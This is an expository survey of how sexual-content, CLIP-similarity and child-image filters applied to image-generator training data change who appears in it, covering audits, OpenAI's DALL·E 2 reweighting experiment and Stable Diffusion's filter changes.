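Developers who never apply a CLIP threshold can still inherit one through their training data. The ReLAION images in MOSS-Image's training data, for example, had already passed a CLIP filter, because ReLAION is a cleaned-up release of LAION-5B. CLIP embeddings also often serve several purposes within a single pipeline. LAION-400M's creators used them both to match captions and to look for illegal content. LAION's aesthetic predictor and NVIDIA's NSFW classifier take CLIP embeddings as input, and deduplication methods such as FairDeDup also compare images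 by embedding.

Two filters that make the same mistakes can skew a dataset either less or more than two that make unrelated ones. Suppose each filter keeps 80% of the images of women and 90% of the images of men, starting from equal numbers. If their mistakes are unrelated, the keep rates multiply and images of women make up 44% of what remains. If both filters reject exactly the same images, the second changes nothing and the share is 47%. But filters built on the same embedding are more likely to disadvantage the same group, while a second filter built on something else might favour women and restore the balance.

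One reason to suspect such a common cause is that Robert Wolfe and colleagues found evidence of sexual objectification bias in nine CLIP models, according to the survey *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024). Their finding concerns the models' embeddings and doesn't show what the filters remove. Hong's team started with data that had already passed an NSFW filter, so their audit can't show how far the two filters overlap.

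Developers still combine these tools. For *Sapiens2* (2026), a family of models for analysing images of people, developers reduced about 4 billion web images to 1 billion using aesthetic scores, CLIP features and embedding-based deduplication. They then balanced the remaining images by pose, viewpoint, clothing, scene and lighting, but the listed attributes do not include gender, age or skin tone.

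### Filtering that is less centred on English

The obvious fix is to train CLIP on more languages, which can be done without losing much performance in English. In *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025), a multilingual CLIP ranked second among the models compared for agreement with human ratings of English captions. But this fix won't help speakers of every language. In *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026), a larger multilingual model did better than a smaller one in Arabic and Chinese but worse in Basque and Luxembourgish. The paper attributes the worse results to the near-absence of those two languages from the training data.

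*Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) takes another approach, translating every caption into English before filtering. This removes the language barrier but leaves the problem of unfamiliar subjects. The paper's examples of things missing from the top-scoring English data include the *yalı*, a Turkish waterside house. Wider training data is not enough by itself either. The classifier that Wang and colleagues trained on multilingual web data did even worse than CLIP on cultural diversity, so selecting for close matches may itself be part of the problem, whichever model is used.

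Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetaCLIP 2*, abandon the similarity score. They compile lists of concepts from Wikipedia and WordNet, a dictionary-like database, in more than 300 languages, and search each caption for them. Pairs with a rare concept always stay, while pairs with only common ones stay with a probability of

$$\frac{t}{\text{number of captions containing the concept}}$$

where $t$ is a limit set separately for each language. In the earlier English version $t$ was 170,000, so a word found in 17 million captions gave each of its pairs a 1% chance. Rarity therefore raises the keep rate, the reverse of exclusion amplification. The Kenyan clinic photograph, with its caption "Grace, outreach visit, March", would at least have a chance, because those are all words that a list drawn from Wikipedia is likely to contain.

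The drawback is that nothing checks whether the caption fits the picture. Even so, adding non-English data raised the larger model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test in English, from 80.5% to 81.3%, though a smaller model still lost accuracy. Chuang's team says removing the language filter also minimises bias. Their benchmarks support that for languages and places, but don't measure whether older women or gay couples are better represented.

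## Do sexual-content filters remove women, and can reweighting undo it?

CLIP filtering scores how well a caption fits its picture, while NSFW classifiers usually score only the picture. These classifiers can remove a larger share of images of women than of men. The web may show women in sexual contexts more often, in which case even a perfect classifier would remove a larger share of their images. The classifier may also wrongly flag ordinary pictures of women as sexual more often than ordinary pictures of men.

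Both causes affect the keep rate. Let $s$ be the share of a group's images that really are sexual, $h$ the share of those that the classifier catches, and $f$ its false positive rate, the share of harmless images that it flags by mistake. Then

$$k = 1 - s\,h - (1-s)\,f$$

Suppose a classifier catches 95% of sexual images and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 2% of the images of men are sexual, the filter keeps 97% of all images of men. If 10% of the images of women are sexual, it keeps 90% of all images of women. But it would also keep about 90% if only 2% of the images of women were sexual and the classifier wrongly flagged 8% of the rest. A count of removed images therefore can't show whether the filter removes more images of women because more of them are sexual or because the classifier wrongly flags more of the harmless ones. A better classifier would fix only the second problem.

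### Sexual content in web data

When Birhane and colleagues searched LAION-400M through its public search page, words such as "Asian", "Nigerian", "aunty" and "abuela" (Spanish for "grandmother") returned pornography. The page ranks images by CLIP similarity, so the problem could have been CLIP rather than the data. The researchers therefore counted captions directly. Of the 37,769 captions containing "Latina", 28.2% had a term such as "porn", "sex" or "hot" in the caption or the image's web address. The figure was 34.1% for "Desi", a word for people from South Asia, and 16.4% for "nun".

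These counts are rough. A string search for "hot" can also match "photo", and "adult" would match a nun costume in adult sizes. LAION-400M's own safety flag rated 79% of the "Desi" matches as unlikely to be NSFW. Birhane's team takes this as a sign that the flag is unreliable, but it could also mean that many of the matches were harmless. The counts also lack a comparison with words for men. Still, *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), a study of how image generators treat attractiveness, cites a Bloomberg finding that 20% of "Latina" captions in Stable Diffusion's training data included explicit terms. Even that lower figure is far above the 3% of all LAION-5B images that its creators' classifier flagged.

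Sexual-content filters may remove an even larger share of captions about LGBTQ+ people than of captions about women. Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2023), in *SoUnD Framework*, applied a topic classifier to the text in LAION-400M and found that many of the topics most associated with terms for sexual identities were sexual. Even for "heterosexuality", the top topic was gay pornography. They estimate that filtering out sexual content could remove "nearly half of the instances of some identity terms". If so, the loss is several times larger than any OpenAI reported for "woman", and it would add to the losses that Hong's team found for captions about LGBTQ+ people at the CLIP step.

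Filters that check only the image also leave some sexual language in the captions. Birhane and colleagues found many harmless pictures with pornographic words in their alt text. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), an audit of hateful text in LAION's datasets, found that filtering by image score alone misses some hateful captions. An ordinary portrait of a woman can therefore pass the filter with a pornographic caption, and training will connect those words with her appearance.

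### How an NSFW classifier learns what to flag

LAION, the non-profit organisation behind these datasets, released its own classifier with LAION-5B. To collect training examples, its developers searched LAION-400M for images with CLIP embeddings close to keywords for five categories: "neutral", "drawing", "porn", "hentai" (sexual anime) and "sexy". The first two count as safe. *LAION-5B* (2022), the paper introducing the dataset, reports that an early version trained on about 682,000 images caught 96.45% of the NSFW images in a hand-checked test set and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the safe ones. The developers then switched to a small network that takes CLIP embeddings as input. According to *Into the LAIONs Den*, they reported 96.1% accuracy on 3,000 hand-labelled images.

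Choosing examples this way could worsen any bias in CLIP. If CLIP embeds ordinary photographs of women close to the word "sexy", some of those photographs become training examples of unsafe images, and the bias then affects the labels as well as the embeddings.

Even an accurate classifier can discard mostly harmless images, because harmless images are far more common than sexual ones. Suppose 2% of a dataset is sexual and the classifier is right 96% of the time on both kinds of image. Out of 10,000 images, it removes 192 of the 200 sexual ones and 392 of the 9,800 harmless ones, so two thirds of what it discards is harmless. The filter's effect on representation then depends more on who appears in the 392 harmless images than on who appears in the 192 sexual ones.

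A filter's overall score doesn't show whether it removes women. In *UnsafeBench* (2024), a comparison of image safety classifiers, the filter built into Stable Diffusion scored highest of three dedicated tools at finding sexual content in LAION-5B (0.833, against 0.783 and 0.650). But *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski et al., 2023) avoided the same filter when judging generated images because of its high false positive rate.

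### Errors on ordinary pictures of people

The most direct evidence on whose images the classifiers wrongly flag comes from Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*. They tested three classifiers:

- a conventional image-recognition network that sorts pictures into five categories much like LAION's, and flags those scoring above 0.7 for "porn";
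- LAION's CLIP-based classifier, also with a cut-off of 0.7;
- Stable Diffusion's built-in filter, which flags an image if its CLIP embedding is too similar to any of 17 undisclosed concepts.

The researchers used two collections of captioned photographs: Google Conceptual Captions (GCC), gathered automatically from the web, and MSCOCO, a standard research dataset from Microsoft. Annotators had already labelled the perceived gender and skin tone of the people shown. The researchers treated every image as safe, so they counted any flag as a false positive. As a control, they used 11,685 pictures without people.

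| False positive rate (%) | Women, GCC | Men, GCC | Women, MSCOCO | Men, MSCOCO | No people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional network | 1.25 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| LAION's classifier | 18.53 | 0.66 | 5.12 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 5.55 | 4.11 | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.12 |

LAION's classifier flagged women in the GCC images 28 times as often as men. Women appear in 36% of the images compared, and removing every flagged image would lower that to 32%. This drop is somewhat larger than the one Hong's team measured for CLIP filtering, and it comes entirely from images flagged by mistake. Stable Diffusion's filter, the other CLIP-based tool, flagged men and women at almost the same rate on MSCOCO, so CLIP embeddings don't inevitably produce a gap this wide.

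The same classifier flagged 18.5% of the women in GCC and 5.1% of those in MSCOCO, which suggests that the content of the pictures also matters. The gap is perhaps because pictures from the open web include more posed or revealing shots. Some of these "errors" may therefore be borderline images, where the two causes overlap.

However, skin is only part of the explanation. Leu and colleagues covered random parts of each image and measured how the score changed to find which regions contributed most. For LAION's classifier, these were mainly faces, especially women's. In one picture, a woman's face contributed most, although a man beside her was showing much more skin. Many of the flagged women were playing sports, eating or posing for a camera, and many of the few flagged men had features that people associate with femininity. Stable Diffusion's filter also reacted to sausages, bananas and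 the holes in doughnuts.

All three classifiers flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people. For LAION's classifier on GCC, the rates were 8.4% and 1.9%. A filter with these errors would slightly raise the share of darker-skinned people in the data. But the 1.9% comes from only about 20 flagged images, and the audit doesn't separate skin tone from gender, so part of the gap could be due to different proportions of women in the two groups.

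The results for age depend on the classifier. LAION's classifier flagged 12.3% of images of people aged 15 to 29, 1.2% of images of children and none of the 223 images of people over 64. Stable Diffusion's filter flagged children most often, at 9.1%. Many of the flagged children were babies without clothes or in nappies, as the newborn in the Kenyan clinic photograph might be.

Leu's team didn't measure how many sexual images each classifier misses, partly because collecting such images raises ethical problems. The audit therefore gives $f$ for women and men but not $h$, and a complete keep rate needs both. Its results are also a reason for caution when auditing generated images. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* uses an NSFW detector to compare how sexualised a model's pictures of women and men are. The paper acknowledges that such detectors flag women more often, so part of any gap it finds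 could come from the detector.

### Nudity in art

Errors are harder to define when the images are art. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024), Riccio, Curto and colleagues tested three other classifiers on 143 contemporary artworks that social media platforms had censored, 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt and 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit. They counted all artistic nudes as safe, but recognised that the boundary is disputed.

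The classifiers flagged between 21.5% and 47.9% of the censored works and between 7.4% and 35.8% of the WikiArt nudes. The most lenient one also missed 28% of the pornography, so it was more tolerant of nudity rather than better at recognising art. Further training on WikiArt nudes and pornography raised accuracy on both to above 95%, but the classifiers still flagged about 40% of the censored contemporary works. The researchers conclude that the image alone may not contain enough information to distinguish art from pornography.

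Two of the three classifiers flagged female nudes more often than male ones (8.3% against 5.5%, and 7.7% against 4.5%), while the third had almost no gap. These differences are much smaller than the 28-fold gap for ordinary photographs. The two studies used different classifiers, but the contrast would make sense if a woman's presence raises a classifier's estimate that a picture is sexual, and does so much more when everyone is clothed than when everyone is naked.

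A filter with equal error rates for men and women would still remove more women from WikiArt, because the collection has four times as many female nudes as male ones. A developer may reasonably decide to exclude all nudity, but that would reduce the number of women in the art data even if the classifier made no mistakes by the developer's definition.

### The DALL·E 2 experiment

OpenAI tested what such filtering does to a trained model while preparing DALL·E 2. It built separate classifiers for sexual and violent images, starting from a written definition and a few hundred positive and negative examples of each category. To reduce false positives, it then had people label images that the current classifier had flagged. To find missed cases, it trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labelled data, looked for harmful images that they tended to miss, and had people label similar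 ones from the unlabelled collection.

OpenAI set the final thresholds to catch nearly all the harmful images and accepted many false positives. It reasoned that teaching a model something new later is much easier than removing something it has already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images didn't violate OpenAI's content policy.

It then trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. As intended, the filtered model generally produced less explicit and violent content when prompted for it. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, while the filtered one drew almost exclusively men.

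OpenAI suggested the same two causes: more sexualised images of women in the data and possible bias in the classifiers. To check whether the filters had disproportionately removed images of women, it compared how often certain words appeared in the captions before and after filtering. The relative frequency of "woman" had fallen by 14% and that of "man" by 6%.

This is unusually good evidence because it combines a count of the data with a controlled training experiment. But OpenAI applied both a sexual-content filter and a violence filter, so the experiment can't separate their effects. If violent images show mostly men, the violence filter would have lowered the frequency of "man", and the sexual-content filter alone would have produced a wider gap than 14% against 6%. OpenAI also gives no percentages for the generated images of CEOs and doesn't say how many pictures it examined.

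### Why the word counts don't explain the CEOs

The fall in the word counts is too small to explain the change in the pictures. If "woman" and "man" had been equally common at the start, the filters would leave women with

$$\frac{0.86}{0.86+0.94}\approx 47.8\%$$

of the total. If women were 20% of the CEOs before filtering, the same losses would reduce them to 18.6%. Nobody would describe either change as a shift to almost exclusively men.

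Guidance, the setting that exaggerates a prompt's influence, can't close the gap by itself. In the simplified formula given earlier, suppose the filter multiplies the odds of a woman by the same factor $c$ both with the prompt ($r_y$) and without it ($r_\varnothing$). Then, at guidance scale $w$, the odds in the output become

$$(c\,r_y)^{w}\,(c\,r_\varnothing)^{1-w} = c\;r_y^{\,w}\,r_\varnothing^{\,1-w}$$

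The output changes by the same factor $c$ at any guidance scale. Here $c$ is 0.86/0.94, or about 0.91.

Guidance magnifies a loss that is larger for one concept than for the rest. In an invented example, women make up 40% of CEOs and half of the people in unprompted pictures, and $w=3$. The unfiltered model would draw 23% of CEOs as women. If the filter multiplied women's odds by 0.91 everywhere, the model would draw 21%. If the filter halved women's odds among CEOs while the overall factor stayed at 0.91, it would draw 4%. A loss specific to the concept, with some amplification, could therefore produce what OpenAI saw.

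Other factors may also contribute. The word count covers only captions that include "woman" or "man", while the prompt "a ceo" most resembles captions that don't mention gender. Seshadri's team found that the share of women in the images can differ greatly between these two kinds of caption, and the filters may have removed more women from the images whose captions don't mention gender. Pornographic captions may also use "girl" or a performer's name more often than "woman". OpenAI presented "a ceo" as an example of amplified bias, so it is probably more extreme than a typical prompt.

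### How reweighting works

OpenAI's remedy was to keep the filters and make some of the remaining images count for more during training. Let $p(x)$ be how common images like $x$ are in the unfiltered data and $q(x)$ how common they are in the filtered data. If $L(x)$ is the training error on an image, then

$$\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,L(x)\right]=\mathbb{E}_p\,[L(x)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_q$ and $\mathbb{E}_p$ are averages over the filtered and unfiltered data. Multiplying each error by $p(x)/q(x)$ thus makes training on the filtered data equivalent to training on the original proportions. This works only if $q(x)$ is above zero wherever $p(x)$ is.

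Nobody can calculate $p(x)$ or $q(x)$ directly for photographs, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. OpenAI drew equal numbers of images from both datasets and trained a classifier to predict which one each came from. An ideal classifier would give

$$P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

Dividing the probability of "unfiltered" by the probability of "filtered" gives $p(x)/q(x)$. If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of being from the unfiltered set, the image's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

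In OpenAI's example with pets, the filter cut dogs from 1/2 of the data to 1/3, so each dog image gets a weight of 1.5. Cats rose from 1/2 to 2/3, so each cat image gets a weight of 0.75. Each remaining dog image then counts twice as much as each cat image, and the two groups have equal total influence again.

Reweighting works only if the classifier is imprecise. Every image that survives the filter was also in the original dataset, so a classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would produce the same ratio, and so the same weight, for every survivor. OpenAI therefore used a deliberately simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model. It could detect that a broad kind of image, such as dogs, had become rarer, but not which individual dog images the filter would remove.

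OpenAI then trained the filtered GLIDE model further with these weights. On the biased examples found earlier, its output became much closer to the unfiltered model's. When each caption was counted according to its image's weight, the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" shrank to about 1%, in opposite directions. The post lists the pair in an inconsistent order, so it isn't clear which word rose. If the two words had started out equally common, women's share would then be either 49.5% or 50.5%. The weights came from the images alone, so the captions are a reasonable independent check on the improvement.

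Reweighting can undo much of the shift a filter causes. In the earlier example of relocated bias, a perfect NSFW filter lowered women's share from 40% to 34%. Giving each remaining image of a woman 1.31 times the weight of each image of a man restores the 40% without bringing back any sexualised images. In this simple case, the developer removes the sexualised association without reducing women's share.

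### What reweighting can't restore

If a filter removes every image of one kind, such as pictures of breastfeeding, reweighting can't bring them back because there are none left to weight. If only a few remain, their weights become very large. When a filter keeps 95% of a dataset but only 1% of one kind of image, each remaining image of that kind needs a weight of 95, which has much the same effect as training on 95 copies of it. That increases the risk of memorisation, which OpenAI was trying to avoid by removing near-duplicates.

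The images of women that pass the filter may also differ from those it removed. If the filter tends to flag women who are playing sports or eating, giving the remaining images more weight could restore the number of women but show them less often doing those things. A count of the word "woman" wouldn't reveal this. OpenAI's weights also depend on CLIP, so they can correct only for differences that a simple classifier can find in a CLIP embedding. If that classifier can't distinguish female CEOs from other women in suits, both groups get roughly the same weight, regardless of how many CEOs the filter removed.

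Reweighting also aims to reproduce the original data, including its biases. The unfiltered GLIDE model already drew more male CEOs than female ones, and perfect reweighting would restore that imbalance. OpenAI acknowledges this and treats the original dataset's biases as a separate problem. The original proportions are also an odd target because they include the pornography. If a fifth of the women in a dataset appear in sexual images, matching the original count after filtering means giving extra weight to the remaining images of women. That may be a good result, but a developer could just as well choose a different proportion of women.

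Díaz and colleagues mention two alternatives for data on queer people. Developers can add new images to rebalance the groups, or keep the sexual text and tag it, so that the model can recognise such content but is less likely to produce it. Tagging would preserve more identity terms, but it gives up OpenAI's main safeguard of keeping such material out of the training data.

### DALL·E 3 and looser filters

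For its next model, OpenAI changed the filters themselves. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) says the company loosened the broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for particularly important categories, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This provided more training data and, according to the company, reduced the model's bias against generating women. In the keep-rate formula, a narrower filter lowers $f$, because fewer harmless images resemble its target, and lowers $s$, because fewer images meet the definition of what to remove.

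The card doesn't give the new thresholds, the number of images recovered or a comparison of models trained with the old and new filters. It does describe a drawback, which is that early versions of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced suggestive pictures from harmless prompts, including one about a picnic. The problem was most noticeable in images of women. OpenAI responded by checking the finished pictures with another classifier, also built on CLIP. If it flags an image, the system generates a new one while steering away from whatever raised the score. In the released version, only 0.7% of the prompts designed to cause the problem still did so.

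Part of the filtering has therefore moved from the training data to the output. On one of OpenAI's test sets, the final version of the output classifier caught 88.1% of the suggestive images and wrongly flagged 10.4% of the others. The card doesn't break down those errors by gender. If they resemble the ones that Leu's team found, the system will block or redraw harmless pictures of women more often than harmless pictures of men. The bias would then have moved to the output too, but it would do less lasting damage there because a developer can replace an output classifier without retraining the model.

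Audits of the finished product can't settle whether the looser training filters helped. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, found that DALL·E produced more women than men in most of their tests, while two versions of Stable Diffusion tended to produce more men. They noticed that OpenAI's system was changing their prompts before generating the images, and suggest that this explains the result. According to the system card, ChatGPT does rewrite prompts to specify more diverse people, but the people the model generates by default also tend to be white, female and young, so the rewriting may not be the only reason for the surplus of women.

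### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, made a similar correction within weeks. It trained version 2.0 on LAION-5B images that LAION's classifier scored at no more than 0.1 out of 1. Leu and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.7 for the same classifier in their audit, so a cut-off of 0.1 would have flagged every image they flagged, and probably many more. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, justified the stricter filter by saying that a model that can generate both children and pornography is too dangerous, so the company had to exclude one of them (Fortune, 2022).

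The filter removed many more people than the company wanted. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made people harder to generate, while architecture and landscapes improved. Leu's control test suggests that this happened because LAION's classifier wrongly flags pictures with people far more often than pictures without them. It wrongly flagged one in 11,685 pictures without people, but 2.1% of the MSCOCO pictures with people and 7.5% of those from GCC. Even if the classifier had treated men and women equally, it would have shifted the data from people towards architecture and landscapes.

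For version 2.1, Stability AI loosened the filter to reduce these false positives. According to the model's page in Microsoft's catalogue, *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, the developers trained version 2.0 for another 55,000 steps with the cut-off at 0.1, and then for 155,000 steps with it at 0.98, which removes only images that the classifier rates as almost certainly sexual. Earlier training had taken 1.4 million steps for the base model, according to a copy of Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-base Model Card*, and another 290,000 for version 2.0, according to Microsoft's page. Only about 8% of all the training steps therefore used the looser filter.

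Stability AI says that version 2.1 produces much better images of people, but reports no figures by gender. Comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, because 2.1 also had more training. The comparison still shows that a developer can recover some of what a strict filter removes without retraining from scratch. OpenAI expected this when it chose to filter too much at first.

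Once a company publishes a model's weights, other people can train it further and undo the effect of its filters, and many users may end up with one of these retrained versions. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) tested the ten most downloaded models on CivitAI, a site where users share modified versions. Given the prompts "woman" and "man", the models mostly showed women naked and men in professional clothes. The contrast was weaker in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL, which most of the ten were based on.

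### What developers disclose in 2025 and 2026

Developers still filter out sexual content, but they publish little that would show the effect on women. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), a study of beauty standards in generated images, chose Freepik and Fal's F-Lite for its emphasis on training only on images marked as safe for work. That label doesn't show how many harmless images of women were excluded, or guarantee that users will see the results as neutral. Across the study, people gave higher NSFW ratings to pictures from negatively worded prompts, for both men and women.

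*Mage-Flow*, one of the more detailed technical reports, uses the same cut-off of 0.1 that Stability AI abandoned, although scores from different classifiers aren't necessarily comparable. Aubin's team removes an image if any one of three classifiers flags it, which catches more sexual images but also removes every image that any of the three flags by mistake. Applied to the three classifiers in Leu's audit, that rule would wrongly remove between 18.5% and 25.3% of the women in GCC and between 4.1% and 5.0% of the men, depending on how much the classifiers' errors overlap. Aubin and colleagues may use classifiers with smaller gender gaps, but they don't report removals by gender.

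OpenAI's two figures from 2022, 14% and 6%, are therefore more informative about gender than anything in these newer reports. OpenAI counted the words across hundreds of millions of captions in a few minutes on its computing cluster, so computing time probably isn't what stops other developers from publishing the same comparison.

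## What happens to related concepts when one kind of image is removed?

A filter that deletes a photograph of breastfeeding because it shows nudity also deletes a picture of a mother, a baby and a living room. Because filters discard whole images, they also reduce the number of examples of whatever tends to appear alongside the targeted concept. Even a filter that makes no mistakes may therefore change the ages and settings of the people left in the dataset.

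The keep-rate formula for sexual-content filters also applies to related concepts if $s$ is the share of a concept's images that show the filter's target. Suppose a filter meant to remove images of children catches 87.3% of them and wrongly flags 18.1% of other images. If 80% of playground pictures and 2% of pictures of politicians include a child, the filter keeps 27% of the playground pictures and 81% of the pictures of politicians.

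### Removing children

The shares of children in that example are invented, but the two error rates come from a real filter. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested a recommendation from child-safety organisations to keep images of children out of any training data that contains adult sexual content. They conclude that such filtering alone gives limited protection, and they also measured its other effects.

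The researchers used two datasets. CC3M has 2.3 million captioned web images, 58% of them without people. LAION-Face has 34.3 million images from LAION-400M in which software had detected a face. For each dataset, they trained the image-generating network of Stable Diffusion 1 from scratch twice, once on all the images and once without those that their filter flagged as showing children. They kept the starting weights, data order and random noise the same.

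The filter removed 27.2% of CC3M and 26.7% of LAION-Face. Children appear in only about 7% and 12% of the images, respectively, so most of what it removed showed no child. One reason is that it searched captions for a long list of words for children and counted matches inside other words. "Brat" matched "celebration", and by the same rule "lad" matches "lady" and "son" matches "person". The filter would therefore have discarded many pictures of adults because of their captions.

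Each model then generated 50 pictures for each of the prompts "woman", "mother" and "playground", and at least three people rated every picture. The table shows the changes relative to the unfiltered model, including those for a more precise filter that the team tried later. "No clear change" means the difference wasn't statistically significant.

| Prompt and measure | CC3M, first filter | CC3M, precise filter | LAION-Face, first filter | LAION-Face, precise filter |
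|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mother": age of the oldest person | +12.5 years | +13.6 years | +8.8 years | no clear change |
| "Mother": odds of a stylised picture | no clear change | 3.6 times | 3.7 times | 3.4 times |
| "Woman": odds of a stylised picture | no clear change | no clear change | 2.2 times | no clear change |
| "Playground": raters' confidence that it shows one | no clear change | −0.9 points | −2.3 points | −1.8 points |

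Mothers probably look older after filtering because young mothers are more often photographed with their children. Suppose a dataset has 70 images of young mothers and 30 of older ones, and a child appears in 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. Removing every image with a child leaves 14 young mothers and 24 older ones, so the older mothers' share rises from 30% to 63%. The paper's introduction says that filtering also makes it harder to get young women from the prompt "woman", but the age difference for that prompt wasn't significant on either dataset.

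"Stylised" here means that raters saw a painting, a doll or something similar instead of a photograph of a person. On LAION-Face, the odds imply that these pictures rose from roughly a fifth of the "mother" results to half. Creţu and colleagues take this as a sign that the filtered model has more trouble producing realistic photographs. The filter may also have caught photographed children more reliably than painted ones, which would have left a larger share of paintings among the remaining images of mothers.

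Filtering made playground images worse on LAION-Face because every image in that dataset contains a face, and the faces in playground pictures usually belong to children. CC3M has many pictures without people, so enough pictures of empty playgrounds probably survived the first filter to prevent this. Filtering arguably improved the "mother" images on CC3M, where raters were more confident that they showed an adult woman, perhaps because fewer of them included children.

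The models are small, and the team trained only one with each filter, so some of the differences could come from chance variation between training runs. The team also doesn't report training a model after removing 27% of the images at random, which would have shown how much of the change came from having less data. They expect larger datasets to retain enough images of playgrounds for a model to learn what they look like. The age shift is less likely to disappear with more data, because it depends on the proportions of young and older mothers that remain, not on the number of images.

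A developer relying on the usual quality scores would have missed most of this. One such score, CMMD, measures how far a set of generated pictures is from real pictures with the same captions. It changed significantly in only two of eight comparisons, both for the model trained on CC3M. It didn't change significantly for LAION-Face, where pictures of playgrounds degraded most.

### A more precise filter

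To test whether false positives caused these changes, the researchers trained another model on each dataset with a more precise filter. On LAION-Face, they matched only whole words. This cut the false positive rate from 18.1% to 7.8%, while the share of children detected fell only from 87.3% to 86.1%. Mothers were no longer significantly older, and pictures of women were no longer more stylised. This would fit with the first filter having mistakenly removed adults, since the new one can keep a picture captioned "lady".

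The precise filter restores few playground images, because most of those removed did show children. With the invented shares from the earlier example, it keeps 30% of playground images and 91% of politician images, compared with 27% and 81% under the less precise filter. Both filters keep playgrounds at about a third of the rate for politicians, so the balance between them barely changes.

On CC3M, the precise filter created a problem with playgrounds that the first filter hadn't. Instead of a word list, it used a language model to estimate from the caption whether the picture was likely to contain a child. The paper doesn't explain the result, but such a model could easily flag "the new playground in the park", which contains no word for a child. False positives would then be rarer overall but more concentrated on the concepts most closely tied to children. The new effect on "mother" may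 reflect little real difference between the filters, because the odds of a stylised picture had already risen 2.4 times with the first one, just short of statistical significance.

### Removing text by accident

A filter can do similar damage without targeting any subject. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* describes in an appendix an early experiment after which the developers left out most filters. They trained one model on 1.18 billion recaptioned ReLAION images and another on the 43% that passed a set of extra rules. An image had to be at least 192 pixels on each side and not too elongated, dark, bright, saturated or uniform. It also needed little watermarked area and a minimum "natural score", which the report doesn't define. None of the rules concerns nudity, and ReLAION had already been through an NSFW check.

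The filtered model almost lost the ability to render text in images. Its text-rendering score on OneIG, a benchmark that averages scores for five abilities, fell from 0.5243 to 0.1180. That drop accounts for about 92% of the fall in the overall OneIG score, from 0.4363 to 0.3482. On DPG-Bench, which tests how well images follow detailed prompts, the two models scored almost the same, at 82.420 and 82.411.

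Posters, slides and screenshots often have plain, bright or strongly coloured backgrounds, so the rules probably discarded many images with text. But the developers applied all the rules at once, so the experiment can't show which one caused the loss. They also ran each version only once and didn't compare the people in the two models' pictures. The experiment is good evidence that harmless-looking rules can unintentionally remove an ability, but it provides no evidence about the effects of filtering nudity.

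### Did nudity filters distort bodies?

Many Stable Diffusion users believe that removing nudity makes a model worse at drawing people in general. Justin Maier, the founder of CivitAI, said in December 2023 that leaving genitals out of the training data affects how a model draws other things, including fingers, according to 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*.

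Stability AI has confirmed part of this account, that the strict filter used for Stable Diffusion 2.0 made people scarce in the training data. It also reported "improved anatomy and hands" in version 2.1, which had a looser filter but also more data and training, so the filter may not explain all of the improvement.

The company also described the shortage as one of people, not of nudes. It used LAION's classifier, which Leu's team found flags many harmless pictures of women, so much of the loss may have been pictures of clothed people. If so, a more accurate classifier could have restored most of the missing arms and hands without letting any pornography back in.

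The evidence from Stable Diffusion 3 is weaker. Stability AI released the 2-billion-parameter Medium version on June 12, 2024, and within days PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024) reported that it kept producing monstrous figures. In the discussion *Girl lying on the grass*, a user named DIOcheng couldn't get a normal picture of that scene, although the older Stable Diffusion XL managed it well. Another user there found the new model excellent at nonhuman objects.

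Stability AI's research paper, which 404 Media quotes, confirms that the company used NSFW detectors to remove explicit images before training. Users and Maier inferred that this filtering caused the distorted bodies. The 404 Media reporter wrote that he didn't know whether they were right, and Stability AI didn't answer his questions. Techzine called the explanation speculation.

Some of the evidence fits the theory badly. Maier said that Stability AI had also filtered adult content out of the data for Stable Diffusion XL, yet that model could draw the girl on the grass. If he is right, filtering alone doesn't cause the failure, although a stricter filter might. Some users also got Stable Diffusion 3 to draw bodies better by putting sexual terms in the negative prompt, which describes what the picture should not contain. A negative prompt changes only how the model generates a picture, so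 part of the problem could be reduced without new training images.

The next release doesn't settle the matter either. In *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5*, Stability AI admits that the earlier Medium model "didn't fully meet our standards" but doesn't say why. The changes it describes are to the architecture and training method, and it doesn't mention a looser filter.

Some evidence suggests that anatomical errors may result from gaps in the training data. Schneider and Hagendorff (*When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, 2024) prompted ten popular Stable Diffusion models, including version 3, for images of nude men and women. The women always had female genitals, but so did some of the men, in about 12% of images. The researchers suspect that the training data contained more female nudity than male. That is plausible, but they examined only the models' output and didn't test any filter.

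In the closest controlled experiment, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (*No Safe Dose*, 2026) trained the same model on 7.9 million images with and without the 96,000 that a safety classifier had flagged for nudity, weapons, violence and other content. Image quality hardly changed. FID, which compares generated images with real ones (lower is better), was 27.9 with the flagged images and 28.1 without them. Scores for prompt matching and predicted human preference were also about the same.

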